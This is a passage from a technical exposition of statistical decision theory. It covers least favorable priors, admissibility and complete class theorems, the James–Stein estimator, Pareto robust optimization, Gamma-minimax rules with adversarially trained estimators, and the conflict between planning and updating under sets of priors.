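The two-point prior is no longer least favorable on wider intervals because its Bayes rule gives estimates near the endpoints even when θ is in the middle. For m = 2, the rule's risk at θ = 0 is about 2.5, higher than the risk of 1 from ignoring the bound and reporting X. Moving some of the prior's weight to the middle would therefore increase the Bayes risk. Casella and Strawderman showed that a prior on the three points −m, 0 and m is least favorable for m between about 1.4 and 1.6, if the weight at 0 makes the risks at all three points equal. That weight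 is roughly a third in the example that Dou and van Eeden plot.

On any bounded interval, the least favorable prior puts all its weight on finitely many points. A least favorable prior puts weight only on values of θ where the minimax rule's risk is largest. In this problem the risk is an analytic function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. An analytic function that reaches its maximum over a bounded interval at infinitely many points must be constant on the whole real line. But the Bayes estimates always lie between −m and m, so the risk grows without limit as θ moves away from that interval. The risk therefore isn't constant, and it reaches its maximum over the interval at only finitely many points.

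The bound becomes less useful as the interval widens. Dou and van Eeden find that knowing the bound lets the learner reduce the worst-case risk, relative to reporting X, by about 80% for m = 0.5, 55% for m = 1 and 42% for m = 1.5. Bickel (1981), in *Minimax Estimation of the Mean of a Normal Distribution*, showed that for large m the minimax risk is approximately 1 − π²/m² (with π = 3.14…), or about 0.90 for m = 10.

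Bickel also found that the least favorable prior is then close to a density proportional to cos²(πθ/2m), which is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the endpoints. Brown's identity implies that the Bayes risk is largest when the Fisher information of X is smallest. A uniform prior gives higher Fisher information, even though it seems to favor no value of θ, because it stops abruptly at ±m and so makes the density of X fall steeply there. The cosine-squared density has Fisher information of exactly π²/m². When the interval is wide compared with the noise in X, this is also approximately the Fisher information of X, which gives Bickel's formula.

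### When a least favorable prior exists

Bounded problems, such as estimating a proportion or a bounded normal mean, satisfy Wald's compactness condition. A sequence of priors on a closed, bounded interval can't lose probability in the limit, and if every rule's risk is continuous in θ, the Bayes risk can't drop at the limiting prior.

A compact parameter space is sufficient but not necessary for a least favorable prior to exist. Lehmann (1952), in *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions*, proved existence under a much weaker restriction for problems with finitely many decisions, including hypothesis tests. For example, suppose θ is either at most −1 or at least 1, and the learner must decide which from one observation X, normal with mean θ and variance 1, losing 1 for a wrong answer. Put probability one half on each of −1 and 1. The Bayes rule follows the sign of X and is wrong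 with probability 0.16 at either value. More extreme values of θ are easier to classify, so the risk is lower everywhere else. The rule's average risk under the prior therefore equals its maximum risk, which makes the prior least favorable. In estimation under squared error, distant values of θ are not easier, so widening the prior keeps raising the Bayes risk.

Another way to keep probability from escaping to infinity is to restrict the priors while leaving θ unbounded. Delatte considers priors under which the average of |θ|^r is at most a fixed number c, for some r > 0. For every such prior, the probability that |θ| exceeds K is at most c/K^r, which shrinks to zero as K grows. For the normal mean, he shows that one of these priors is least favorable whenever the loss is |error|^p with p ≥ 1, which recovers a 1994 theorem of David Donoho and Iain Johnstone.

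Feldman (1991), in *Constrained Minimax Estimation of the Mean of the Normal Distribution*, showed that under squared error and a bound on an even moment of the prior, the least favorable prior is either normal or discrete. The normal case is easy to verify when the bound is E[θ²] ≤ τ². A linear estimator aX has average risk a² + (1 − a)²E[θ²], which is highest under any prior with E[θ²] = τ². The N(0, τ²) prior meets this condition, and its Bayes estimator is linear. No permitted prior gives that estimator a higher average risk, so the normal prior is least favorable among the permitted priors.

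Delatte's new existence result concerns *sparse* priors, which put probability at least some fixed ε on θ = 0 and leave the rest unrestricted. Statisticians use them when they expect many effects to be exactly zero. The unrestricted part can still escape to infinity, so the argument from bounded moments doesn't apply. Peter Bickel and John Collins showed existence for squared error in 1983, and Delatte extends the result to |error|^p for every p ≥ 1.

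His proof counts any escaped probability as contributing the minimax risk of the unrestricted problem, which is 1 under squared error. The Bayes risk then no longer drops at the limit, so a maximum exists, though some probability may be missing from the maximizing prior. Suppose some is missing. If the learner's best reply had a risk above 1 at some finite θ, Nature could gain by moving the missing probability there, contradicting the maximum. If the risk never exceeded 1, the reply would be minimax for the unrestricted problem and would have to be X itself, but X is not a Bayes rule for a prior with a fixed mass at zero. So no probability escapes. The mass at zero leads the learner to shrink estimates toward zero, and Nature gains more by exploiting that shrinkage at moderate values of θ than by moving θ to infinity.

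Under squared error, the least favorable sparse prior is unique and symmetric, and it places its mass on infinitely many separate points. Colin Mallows conjectured that these points would be the integers, with probabilities that decline exponentially. Koenker and Gu computed the prior numerically for a mass of 0.2 at zero and found that the probabilities decline almost exponentially, but the gaps between neighboring points in the right tail range from 1.29 to 1.96.

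## Wald's complete class theorem and dominated worst-case rules

When a least favorable prior exists and the minimax and maximin values agree, the minimax rule is a Bayes rule. Wald's complete class theorem extends beyond minimax rules and shows that, under suitable conditions, every rule that no other rule improves on is a Bayes rule for some prior. A minimax rule can sometimes be improved on, because another rule may have the same worst case, never do worse, and do better in some cases.

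### Admissible rules and complete classes

One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. For the doctor with a test, treating only patients who test positive dominates treating 80% of patients at random regardless of the result, so the doctor should prefer the first rule under any prior.

A set of rules is a *complete class* if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. In an *essentially complete* class, the rule inside only has to be at least as good in every state. Either way, a learner loses nothing by choosing from the class. A complete class is *minimal* if it contains no smaller complete class. If a minimal complete class exists, it consists of exactly the admissible rules.

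An admissible rule may not exist. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives an example with a single state, in which the learner picks a number greater than 0 and at most 1, and the loss equals that number. Halving any choice lowers the loss, so no rule is admissible.

### The supporting line is a prior

The doctor with a test has four rules that don't involve a lottery.

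| Rule | Risk if ill | Risk if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 4 | 0 |
| Treat if positive | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Always treat | 0 | 1 |
| Treat if negative | 3.6 | 0.8 |

If we plot the risks as points, with the risk for the ill on the horizontal axis, the lotteries fill the parallelogram with these four corners. The admissible rules lie on its lower-left boundary, which runs from "never treat" through "treat if positive" to "always treat". From any other point, the doctor can lower the risk in one state without raising it in the other.

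The line (2/3)x + (1/3)y = 1/3 passes through "treat if positive" and "always treat", and the whole parallelogram lies on or above it. Its coefficients give a prior under which two thirds of patients are ill. Every rule on the segment between these two rules, including the minimax rule with risk 1/3 in both states, has average risk 1/3 under this prior, and no rule has a lower average risk. The other segment lies on the line (1/19)x + (18/19)y = 4/19, so its rules are Bayes for p = 1/19.

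*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives the general proof for k states and finite risks. Each rule is a point with k coordinates, one risk per state, and randomization makes the set of these points convex. The set remains convex when it is enlarged to include every point that is at least as high in all coordinates as some rule's point.

Let r\* be the point of an admissible rule. It must lie on the boundary of the enlarged set. If it were in the interior, the set would contain a point lower than r\* in every coordinate, and some rule would have risks at or below that point and so dominate the admissible rule. At any boundary point of a convex set there is a supporting hyperplane, which means that there are numbers π₁, …, πₖ, not all zero, with

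π₁r₁ + … + πₖrₖ ≥ π₁r₁\* + … + πₖrₖ\*

for every point r in the set. None of these numbers can be negative. Raising the jth coordinate of r\* by t > 0 gives another point in the set, and the inequality for that point reduces to tπⱼ ≥ 0. Dividing the numbers by their sum therefore turns them into a prior, and by the inequality the admissible rule has the lowest average risk under it. The separating line behind the minimax theorem is the special case at the point where the quadrant touches the risk set.

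For the Bayes rules to be a complete class, each inadmissible rule must also have an admissible rule that dominates it. Among all the rules whose risk is no higher than the inadmissible rule's in any state, the one with the smallest total risk is such a rule. Any rule that dominated it would meet the same condition and have a smaller total, so it is admissible. A smallest total exists if the set of rules is compact and the risks are lower semicontinuous, but there is none in the halving example.

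Conversely, if a prior gives positive weight to each of finitely many states, every Bayes rule for it with finite average risk is admissible, because a dominating rule would have lower average risk.

### Limits of Bayes rules

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, extended the result to infinite problems. Under conditions he described as weak, for any rule that is not Bayes, some Bayes rule has no higher risk in any state. According to Duanmu and Roy, the conditions are that the parameters form a compact set in a Euclidean space, the density of the data is continuous, the loss is continuous in the parameter, the set of actions is compact, and each prior has a unique Bayes rule.

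The conclusion that admissible rules are Bayes fails for an unrestricted normal mean, which violates these conditions. The estimator X has risk 1 for every θ and is admissible, but it is not a Bayes rule. If some estimator dominated X, its risk would be below 1 by at least a fixed amount on some interval, because risk is continuous in θ here. For large τ, the prior N(0, τ²) gives that interval a probability roughly proportional to 1/τ, so the estimator's average risk would be below 1 by at least a fixed multiple of 1/τ. But the Bayes risk, which is the lowest possible average risk, is only 1/(1 + τ²) below 1. That gap is smaller once τ is large enough, so no estimator dominates X. Statisticians call this argument *Blyth's method*.

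By the time of his 1950 book, Wald had enlarged the class in two ways. The first adds rules that are "Bayes in the wide sense", now usually called *extended Bayes*. A rule is extended Bayes if, for every ε > 0, there is a prior under which its average risk is within ε of the Bayes risk. These rules form an essentially complete class whenever the set of rules is compact and the risk is lower semicontinuous in the rule, with no condition on the states.

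The second adds limits of Bayes rules. In Lawrence Brown's modern version, if the loss is strictly convex in the action and grows without bound for distant actions (with some technical conditions on the data and actions), every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules for priors on finitely many states. The estimator X is the limit of the Bayes estimators τ²X/(1 + τ²) as τ grows. Jerome Sacks observed that X also results from applying Bayes' rule formally to a uniform weight over the whole real line, which is an *improper* prior because its total is infinite.

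Both enlarged classes also contain dominated rules. In the earlier example where Nature picks an integer n, action B (loss 1) is extended Bayes, but action A (loss 1 − 1/n) dominates it.

### Priors with infinitesimal weights

Duanmu and Roy keep priors as probability distributions but enlarge the number system to the *hyperreal* numbers. These include *infinitesimals*, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number, and their reciprocals, which are infinite. A normal prior can then have an infinite variance τ², and the average risk of X under this prior exceeds the Bayes risk by the infinitesimal 1/(1 + τ²).

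They prove that a rule with finite risk comes within an infinitesimal of the Bayes risk for some such prior exactly when it is *extended admissible*. This means that no other rule lowers the risk in every state by at least the same fixed positive amount. The equivalence holds without assuming compactness or continuity. Action B is extended admissible because the improvement from switching to A shrinks toward zero as n grows. They also derive a theorem in ordinary numbers, that the extended admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules if the parameter space is compact and all risks are continuous.

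Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, show that if the learner can randomize, a rule is admissible exactly when it is the best ordinary rule under some prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. B fails this stricter test because A has a lower average loss under every such prior.

An example shows why the weight may have to be infinitesimal. Suppose θ is 0 or 1, and the learner guesses it without data and is scored by squared error. The guess 0 is admissible, because every other guess has positive risk at θ = 0. If the prior gives θ = 1 a weight w, the average loss of a guess a is a² − 2wa + w, which is lowest at a = w. If w is an ordinary real number, the guess 0 is therefore Bayes only when w = 0. But if w is a positive infinitesimal, a² is larger than 2wa for every ordinary guess a other than 0, so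 0 is the best ordinary guess.

The proof relies on the fact that, with finitely many states and lotteries over finitely many rules, every admissible rule is Bayes for a prior with positive weight on every state. Duanmu and colleagues place all the states and rules of an infinite problem inside *hyperfinite* sets, which are infinite but share the formal properties of finite sets, and apply the finite theorem there. They also prove that a version of Blyth's method with infinitesimals can in principle establish the admissibility of any admissible rule. They use it to show that the Graybill–Deal estimator, which combines the means of two samples using weights based on their sample variances, is admissible within a certain class of unbiased estimators. Its admissibility among all estimators remains open.

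Other recent work looks for complete classes using orderings that don't compare risks. An *e-variable* is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in a hypothesis, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. One e-variable dominates another if it is never smaller and sometimes larger. *Testing hypotheses generated by constraints* (2025) proves that a minimal complete class exists when the hypothesis has a reference measure, and gives a hypothesis for which none exists. *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* (2026) finds a minimal complete class for a family of tests on data that arrive one observation at a time. For example, when the hypothesis is that observations between 0 and 1 have mean 1/2, the tests in the class multiply factors of the form 1 + λ(x − 1/2), where x is the current observation and λ may depend on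 earlier ones. These tests are betting strategies, and their admissibility does not come from a supporting prior.

### What the prior does not guarantee

The prior the theorem provides need not be unique. "Treat if positive" is a Bayes rule for every p from 1/19 to 2/3, so we can infer little about the doctor's beliefs from the rule. The doctor may not have any, since the proof derives the prior from the shape of the risk set. This doesn't settle whether the theorem is still an argument for being a Bayesian.

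Admissibility is also a weak requirement. An estimator of a normal mean that ignores the data and always returns 3 is admissible, because a dominating estimator would need zero risk at θ = 3. The constant estimator is a Bayes rule for someone certain that θ = 3.

Polson and Zantedeschi add that a sequence of admissible rules may require a different prior at each sample size. For example, each minimax estimator of a proportion is admissible, but the variance of its least favorable prior shrinks as the number of trials grows, so no single prior produces them all.

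A Bayes rule can also be inadmissible if its prior gives some states zero weight. Suppose the doctor's only test is for a marker that appears in 10% of ill patients and never in healthy ones. Under the prior p = 0, never treating and treating only patients with the marker both have an average risk of 0, so both are Bayes rules. But treating patients with the marker lowers the risk for the ill from 4 to 3.6 and leaves the risk for the healthy at 0, so it dominates never treating. Never treating would not be a Bayes rule under any prior with p > 0.

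### The James–Stein estimator

Suppose the learner observes d independent normal variables X = (X₁, …, X_d) with unknown means θ = (θ₁, …, θ_d) and variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Reporting X has risk d for every θ and is minimax. Charles Stein discovered in 1955 that it is nevertheless inadmissible when d is at least 3. The James–Stein estimator, which he later developed with Willard James, is

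(1 − (d − 2)/‖X‖²)X,

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared observations. Shrinking toward zero makes sense because noise lengthens X. The expected value of ‖X‖² is ‖θ‖² + d.

To find the risk, subtract cX/‖X‖² from X for some constant c and expand the squared error. Relative to reporting X, the loss changes by −2c(X − θ)·X/‖X‖² + c²/‖X‖². Integration by parts against the normal density gives

E[(X − θ)·X/‖X‖²] = (d − 2)E[1/‖X‖²],

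so the risk is d − [2c(d − 2) − c²]E[1/‖X‖²]. It is smallest at c = d − 2, where it equals

d − (d − 2)²E[1/‖X‖²].

This risk is below d for every θ. At θ = 0 the expectation is 1/(d − 2), so the risk is 2, however large d is. For d = 10, the risk rises to about 6.2 when every mean is 1 and to about 9.8 when ‖θ‖ = 20, and it approaches 10 as θ moves further out. The James–Stein estimator therefore has the same worst-case risk as X, so the two are tied under the minimax criterion.

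The James–Stein estimator lowers the total risk, but its risk for an individual mean can be higher than that of the corresponding observation. The estimator is also inadmissible. When ‖X‖² is below d − 2, its multiplier is negative and reverses the signs of the observations. A version that replaces the negative multiplier with zero dominates it.

Blyth's method cannot prove that X is admissible in three or more dimensions. In d dimensions, the prior N(0, τ²) on each mean gives a small ball a probability proportional to 1/τ^d, while the average risk of X exceeds the Bayes risk by d/(1 + τ²). When d is at least three, the probability shrinks faster than the excess as τ grows, so the method yields no contradiction. In two dimensions they shrink at the same rate, and X is still admissible, but the proof requires other priors.

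*The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes a Bayesian interpretation of the estimator. Under this normal prior, the Bayes estimator multiplies X by 1 − 1/(1 + τ²). A learner who does not know τ² can estimate it from the data, and the resulting estimator is close to James–Stein. When θ follows the prior, (d − 2)/‖X‖² is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²).

X can be minimax and dominated because this problem has no least favorable prior. No rule can dominate a minimax rule that is the unique Bayes rule for a least favorable prior, because the dominating rule would also be Bayes for that prior. If there are finitely many states and the minimax and maximin values are equal, no rule can dominate a minimax rule when a least favorable prior gives every state positive weight. Domination remains possible when the least favorable prior gives some states zero weight and has several Bayes rules.

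### Ties in robust optimization

Such ties are common in *robust optimization*, which chooses a decision by its worst payoff over a set of scenarios. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a minimal planning example with two candidate models of the environment. One policy earns 1 under both models, and another earns 1 under the first and 2 under the second. Both policies have the best worst-case payoff, but the second policy dominates the first. Another policy may do better than a worst-case optimum in some models, but not in all of them, because that would raise the worst case.

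Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, drew attention to dominated worst-case rules in linear problems. A worst-case optimum is *Pareto robustly optimal* if no other decision does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. This condition is admissibility, with scenarios as the states.

*Pareto Robust Optimization on Euclidean Vector Spaces* (Adelhütte, Biefel and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory beyond linear problems and illustrates it with a logistics company that can open five hubs. In the worst scenario, every choice of five hubs earns 25. Two particular hubs earn more in other scenarios, and a choice that includes both earns up to 30. A solver that maximizes only worst-case earnings may leave them out.

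A second optimization can break the tie. The first optimization finds all the decisions with the best worst-case payoff. The second selects the one that does best in a chosen scenario from the *relative interior* of the scenario set, meaning away from its edges. In one such scenario for the hub problem, the payoff is 28 for a choice with both special hubs, 25.5 for a choice with one, and 25 for a choice with neither.

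Adelhütte and colleagues prove that this selection works when the scenario set is compact and convex and the payoff is affine in the scenario, meaning linear plus a constant. A scenario in the relative interior can be written as a blend that gives positive weight to any other chosen scenario in the set. If another decision dominated the selected one, it would do strictly better in some scenario and at least as well in the rest, so it would also do better in the blend. The blend serves the same purpose as a prior with positive weight on every state. Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so the same selection applies to DRO over a set of distributions on finitely many outcomes.

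If listing all the worst-case optima is too hard, one can test a single solution by maximizing the payoff in the interior scenario over all decisions that do at least as well as that solution in every scenario. If the maximum is no higher than the solution's own payoff in the interior scenario, the solution is undominated. Otherwise, the maximizer dominates it and is itself undominated.

In numerical experiments on portfolio choice, inventory and project management, *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* found that choosing undominated solutions could bring significant gains. This required an extra optimization of the same complexity as the original robust problem. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) reports that distributionally robust problems typically have many solutions with the same worst-case expected payoff, most of which perform poorly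 under average conditions.

The selection has to compare all the rules the decision maker could use. Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*, give an example from radiotherapy. Two parts of a tumor each need a dose somewhere between 50 and 60, and the doctor learns the exact requirements between two treatment stages. Each stage delivers a dose of 20 to 40, and both parts receive the same total. The doctor wants to keep that total low to spare healthy tissue.

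If the doctor fixes both doses in advance, they have to total 60, and every split is undominated among fixed plans. A plan that adapts the second dose can do better, but only if the first dose was not too high. When both parts turn out to need 50, a first dose of 25 allows a total of 50, but a first dose of 35 brings the total to at least 55 because the second dose is at least 20. Both adaptive plans still give 60 in the worst case, so a doctor who compared only fixed plans could choose a first dose of 35 without noticing that 25 dominates it.

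## Worst case over a set of priors (Gamma-minimax)

A Bayes rule is chosen for one prior, and a minimax rule for the worst of all possible priors, including implausible ones. Decision makers often know enough to rule out some priors but not enough to settle on one. Suppose the doctor with the test knows that between 10% and 40% of patients are ill. Treating only patients who test positive has an average risk of 0.2 + 0.2p, which is at most 0.28 in that range. The minimax rule, which also treats one in six of those who test negative, has an average risk of 1/3 at every p.

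A *Gamma-minimax rule* minimizes the largest average risk, sup r(δ, π), over a set Γ of priors. Herbert Robbins proposed the criterion in 1951. The rule is a Bayes rule if Γ contains a single prior and a minimax rule if Γ contains all priors. In *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage for Signals with Low SNR*, Vimalajeewa, DasGupta and colleagues describe the criterion as a compromise between having a single prior and having none.

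If a rule δ₀ is Bayes for a prior π₀ in Γ, and no prior in Γ gives it an average risk above B(π₀), then δ₀ is Gamma-minimax and π₀ is the least favorable member of Γ. The proof uses the same chain of inequalities as for minimax rules. For the doctor, the least favorable member is p = 0.4, where "treat if positive" is a Bayes rule with average risk 0.28. The rule's risk for ill patients is 0.4, but no permitted prior makes illness likely enough to raise the average above 0.28. If the range extended beyond p = 2/3, the least favorable member would be 2/3 and the doctor would use the minimax rule.

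### Moments, contamination and bounded support

Moment constraints limit averages under the prior. Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, consider ten observations from an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. The researcher wants to estimate the distribution's mean θ under squared error and knows only that the prior expectation of θ is 0.3.

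We can solve this problem with the Beta priors used for estimating a proportion. For 0–1 data, the θ² term in the Bayes estimator's risk disappears when a + b = √n. Setting a = 0.3√n gives the prior the required mean, and with n = 10 the risk is approximately

R(θ) = (0.9 + 4θ)/173.

The risk is linear in θ, so its average depends only on the mean of θ, and every permitted prior over 0–1 distributions gives the same average risk, 0.0121. As in the unrestricted problem, 0–1 data are the worst case, so the estimator, 0.072 plus 0.760 times the sample mean, is Gamma-minimax. Its risk rises to 0.028 at θ = 1, about twice the unrestricted minimax risk of 0.0144, but a prior with mean 0.3 can put at most 30% of its weight there.

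Moment constraints can also express beliefs about ranges. For example, the belief that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.4 with probability at least 95% is a lower bound of 0.95 on the prior mean of the function that equals 1 inside that range and 0 outside it.

A contamination set starts from a base prior π₀ and allows every mixture (1 − ε)π₀ + επ, where π is arbitrary. (Huber's better-known contamination changes the distribution of the data instead of the prior.) The largest average risk of a rule δ over this set is

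(1 − ε) r(δ, π₀) + ε sup R(δ, θ),

so ε sets how much the worst case counts relative to the base prior. If the doctor's base prior is p = 0.1, the mixtures range from 0.1(1 − ε) to 0.1 + 0.9ε. The upper end passes 2/3 at ε ≈ 0.63. Up to that point "treat if positive" is Gamma-minimax, and beyond it the doctor should use the minimax rule.

Bounded support restricts the prior to an interval. If Γ contains every prior on the interval, the problem is ordinary minimax estimation of a bounded parameter. Statisticians often add conditions, such as symmetry, a single peak or a fixed probability at zero.

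### Shrinking wavelet coefficients

A wavelet transform turns a signal into coefficients that measure its detail at different scales and positions. Most coefficients of a typical noiseless signal are close to zero, while noise affects all of them. A common way to remove noise is therefore to shrink the small coefficients toward zero and then reverse the transform.

*Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic, 2022) models each observed coefficient d as normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1. Every prior in the set gives θ = 0 a fixed probability w. The remaining probability, 1 − w, can be distributed over [−m, m] in any way that adds no mass at zero. The bound m reflects a limit on the signal's total energy.

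Because w is fixed, Nature controls only the second part, and its best reply to a given rule is to put that part where the rule's risk is highest. A natural guess is to split it equally between −m and m. The Bayes rule for the resulting three-point prior is

δ(d) = m·sinh(md) / [cosh(md) + (w/(1 − w))e^(m²/2)].

With w = 0, the estimator is m·tanh(md), the rule for a bounded normal mean. With w = 0.9 and m = 2.5, it turns an observation of 1 into 0.07, 2 into 0.66, 3 into 2.04 and 4 into 2.45. It shrinks small observations almost to zero, and no estimate exceeds 2.5 in absolute value.

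The guess is correct if the rule's risk over [−m, m] is highest at the endpoints. The risk at zero can be much lower, because Γ forces Nature to keep weight there. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic found numerically that the condition holds up to a limit that grows with w:

| Probability of θ = 0 | Largest m for which the three-point prior is least favorable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 2.28 |
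| 0.9 | 2.70 |
| 0.99 | 3.10 |

What happens beyond the limit depends on w. When w is below about 0.45, the risk near zero exceeds the risk at the endpoints. When w is between about 0.45 and 0.65, the risk at two peaks inside the interval does. For larger w, the risk starts to fall just before the endpoints. In each case, moving some probability inward would raise the average risk.

In simulations with nine test signals of 1,024 points each, the method roughly matched or beat eight existing methods when the noise was strong, especially on smooth signals. With weaker noise, it did better on only a few signals. These results are not a clean test of the theorem, because the rules tested were probably not exactly Gamma-minimax. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic estimated m from the largest observation, and with unit noise and this many points, their formula usually gives a value above 4, higher than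 any limit in their table.

### Training an estimator against an adversary

In most problems, the least favorable prior is hard to guess. Older algorithms search for it by repeatedly computing a Bayes rule, finding a distribution on which that rule does badly, and adding the distribution to the prior. Montiel Olea and Zubova's mirror ascent for a bounded normal mean is a recent, related method. Such methods are practical for one parameter, but *Learning to learn from data* (Luedtke, Carone and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which the number of points in the least favorable prior grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

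They avoid computing Bayes rules by training the estimator itself. One neural network takes a whole dataset as input and returns an estimate, a prediction function or a confidence interval. A second network plays Nature and generates the distributions from which the training datasets are drawn. In the alternating version, the program simulates datasets, adjusts the first network to lower its average risk under Nature's current prior, then adjusts the second to raise it. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce samples that a discriminator can't distinguish from real data. Here, though, the second network generates the estimation problems, and training requires no real data.

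Luedtke and colleagues seek ordinary minimax procedures. They prove that if the risk is convex in the procedure and the class of procedures is unrestricted, a version of their method that fully solves for the worst distribution at each step comes within order K^(−1/2) log K of the minimax risk after K steps. When the risk is not convex, they prove convergence only to a local minimum. In their experiments, the trained procedures compared favorably with standard practice.

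Qiu and Luedtke extended the approach to sets of priors with moment constraints. Their method represents the prior as weights on a finite grid of candidate distributions rather than as a network. With the estimator fixed, the average risk and the constraints are linear in the weights, so a linear program finds the worst permitted prior. The algorithm then takes a gradient step to improve the estimator against that prior. Once the estimator stabilizes, a random search adds distributions that fit the prior information and for which the estimator has high risk, and training resumes on the larger grid.

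They tested the method on the problem with prior mean 0.3. Training a linear estimator this way gave 0.072 plus 0.763 times the sample mean, which is almost exactly the theoretical solution. A network that started from random weights and was not given the sample mean as an input reached the same average risk of 0.012.

Their harder test used an ecological dataset of 1,088 observations in 188 categories as the true population. From a sample of 100, the estimator had to predict how many new categories another 200 observations would reveal (48 on average). A second task was to estimate the population's entropy, a measure of diversity. The networks received existing estimators as inputs and started from them. The table gives the mean squared error on the true population.

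| Estimator | New categories | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing estimator tested | 146 | 0.041 |
| Gamma-minimax, strong prior information | 22 | 0.033 |
| Gamma-minimax, weak prior information | 56 | 0.040 |
| Gamma-minimax, almost no prior information | 76 | 0.046 |

The gain is large for the number of new categories, where the sample alone provides little information, and small for entropy, where the existing estimator already converges at the best possible rate. The strong version of the prior information placed the expected number of new categories between 40 and 55 with probability at least 95%. The prior information was correct in every case, so the experiment measures how much accurate information helps. The guarantee does not cover a researcher whose set of priors excludes the true one.

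There is also no guarantee that a computed solution is close to Gamma-minimax. Qiu and Luedtke prove that the estimators approach a Gamma-minimax rule as the grid fills the space, if each intermediate problem is solved exactly. But gradient descent on a network may stop at a local minimum, and the stopping test can pass because the newly added distributions were not difficult enough.

### When the plan conflicts with the update

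So far the decision maker has chosen a complete rule before seeing the data. With a single prior, the result is the same if the decision maker instead waits for the data, conditions the prior on them and chooses the best action. With a set of distributions, the two procedures can lead to different decisions.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, give a small example in which Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. An agent sees a signal X, also 0 or 1, and predicts Y, losing 1 for a wrong prediction. The agent knows nothing about how X relates to Y, so the set contains every joint distribution of X and Y in which Y = 1 has probability 2/3.

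An agent that plans ahead should ignore X and predict 1. This rule is wrong with probability 1/3 under every distribution in the set. One of those distributions makes X and Y independent, so X carries no information about Y and no rule can have an error below 1/3 under that distribution. "Always predict 1" is therefore a Bayes equalizer rule, so it is minimax and the independent distribution is least favorable.

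Independence is least favorable here because a signal can never raise the Bayes risk, so the risk is highest when the signal carries no information about Y. The argument works for any loss that depends only on Y and the action. Under this loss, other distributions are least favorable too. For example, if X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Y = 1 has probability 1/2 given X = 0 and 5/6 given X = 1, then predicting 1 is still optimal after either signal and the error is still 1/3.

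Now suppose the agent waits, sees X = 0, and conditions every distribution in the set on it. Some distributions make Y = 1 certain after X = 0 and others make it impossible, so the conditional probability of Y = 1 can be anything from 0 to 1. The choice with the smallest worst-case error is now to toss a fair coin, with an error of 1/2. The same happens after X = 1. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. The agent's choices are *time inconsistent*, because it knows in advance that it will toss a coin after either signal and that doing so is worse than its original plan.

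The coin toss guards against two worst cases, Y = 0 after one signal and Y = 0 after the other. They can't both be true, because Y = 1 would then have probability 0 instead of 2/3. Conditioning on one signal at a time drops this constraint, which the plan takes into account.

### Replies to the conflict

Grünwald and Halpern argue that the two answers belong to different games. In one, an opponent chooses the joint distribution before X appears, and "always predict 1" is optimal both before and after the agent sees X. In the other, the opponent chooses after seeing X, and the coin toss is optimal throughout. Information can hurt the agent in the second game because the opponent receives it too. The agent's choices are consistent as long as it keeps to one game.

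They also show that the conflict does not arise for *rectangular* sets. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of a permitted distribution for X with permitted conditional distributions for Y, one for each signal. For such a set, every rule that is minimax after updating is also minimax in advance. The converse holds if every distribution in the set gives each signal positive probability. Adding the missing combinations makes any set rectangular, but in the example this would add every joint distribution of X and Y, and the agent would give up the knowledge that Y = 1 has probability 2/3.

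Ignoring the signal can also be the wrong plan. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with a goat behind it, and the contestant may switch. If switching has a small cost c, the best plan is still to always switch. A contestant who ignores which door the host opened will stay, while one who conditions every prior in the set on the opened door will switch with probability 1/(2 + c).

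The agent can recover ordinary updating by using a least favorable distribution as its prior. The planned rule is Bayes for that distribution, so the planned action is still optimal after the agent conditions on X. In the example, the independent distribution still gives Y = 1 probability 2/3 after either signal. The other least favorable distribution above leaves a tie between actions after X = 0, so the agent would have to remember which action it had planned. A least favorable distribution also depends on the loss, which makes it an odd candidate for a belief.

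The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld sees the conflict as a reason to reject the worst-case criterion. Under that criterion, an agent who expects to toss a coin after seeing X would accept an added loss of up to 1/6 to avoid a free observation. In a 2004 paper he contrasted the criterion with *E-admissibility*, Isaac Levi's rule that a choice is permissible if it is optimal under at least one distribution in the set. Both predictions are permissible after X = 0, so the agent may carry out the original plan but does not have to. E-admissibility would also allow the agent to predict 0 after either signal, although "always predict 0" is not optimal in advance under any distribution in the set.

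*Infra-Bayesianism* keeps the worst-case criterion but changes the update so that a plan that was optimal before an observation is still optimal after it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the theory in 2020 for agents whose hypotheses may not include a full description of their environment. In terms of losses, the update keeps, for each distribution, the unnormalized probabilities of the outcomes that remain possible and a constant equal to the expected loss in the cases that did not occur.

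In the example, let a be the probability that X = 0 and Y = 0, and c the probability that X = 0 and Y = 1. The plan is to predict 1 if X = 1, so that case contributes an expected loss of 1/3 − a. If the agent predicts 1 with probability t after seeing X = 0, the total is

ta + (1 − t)c + (1/3 − a) = 1/3 + (1 − t)(c − a).

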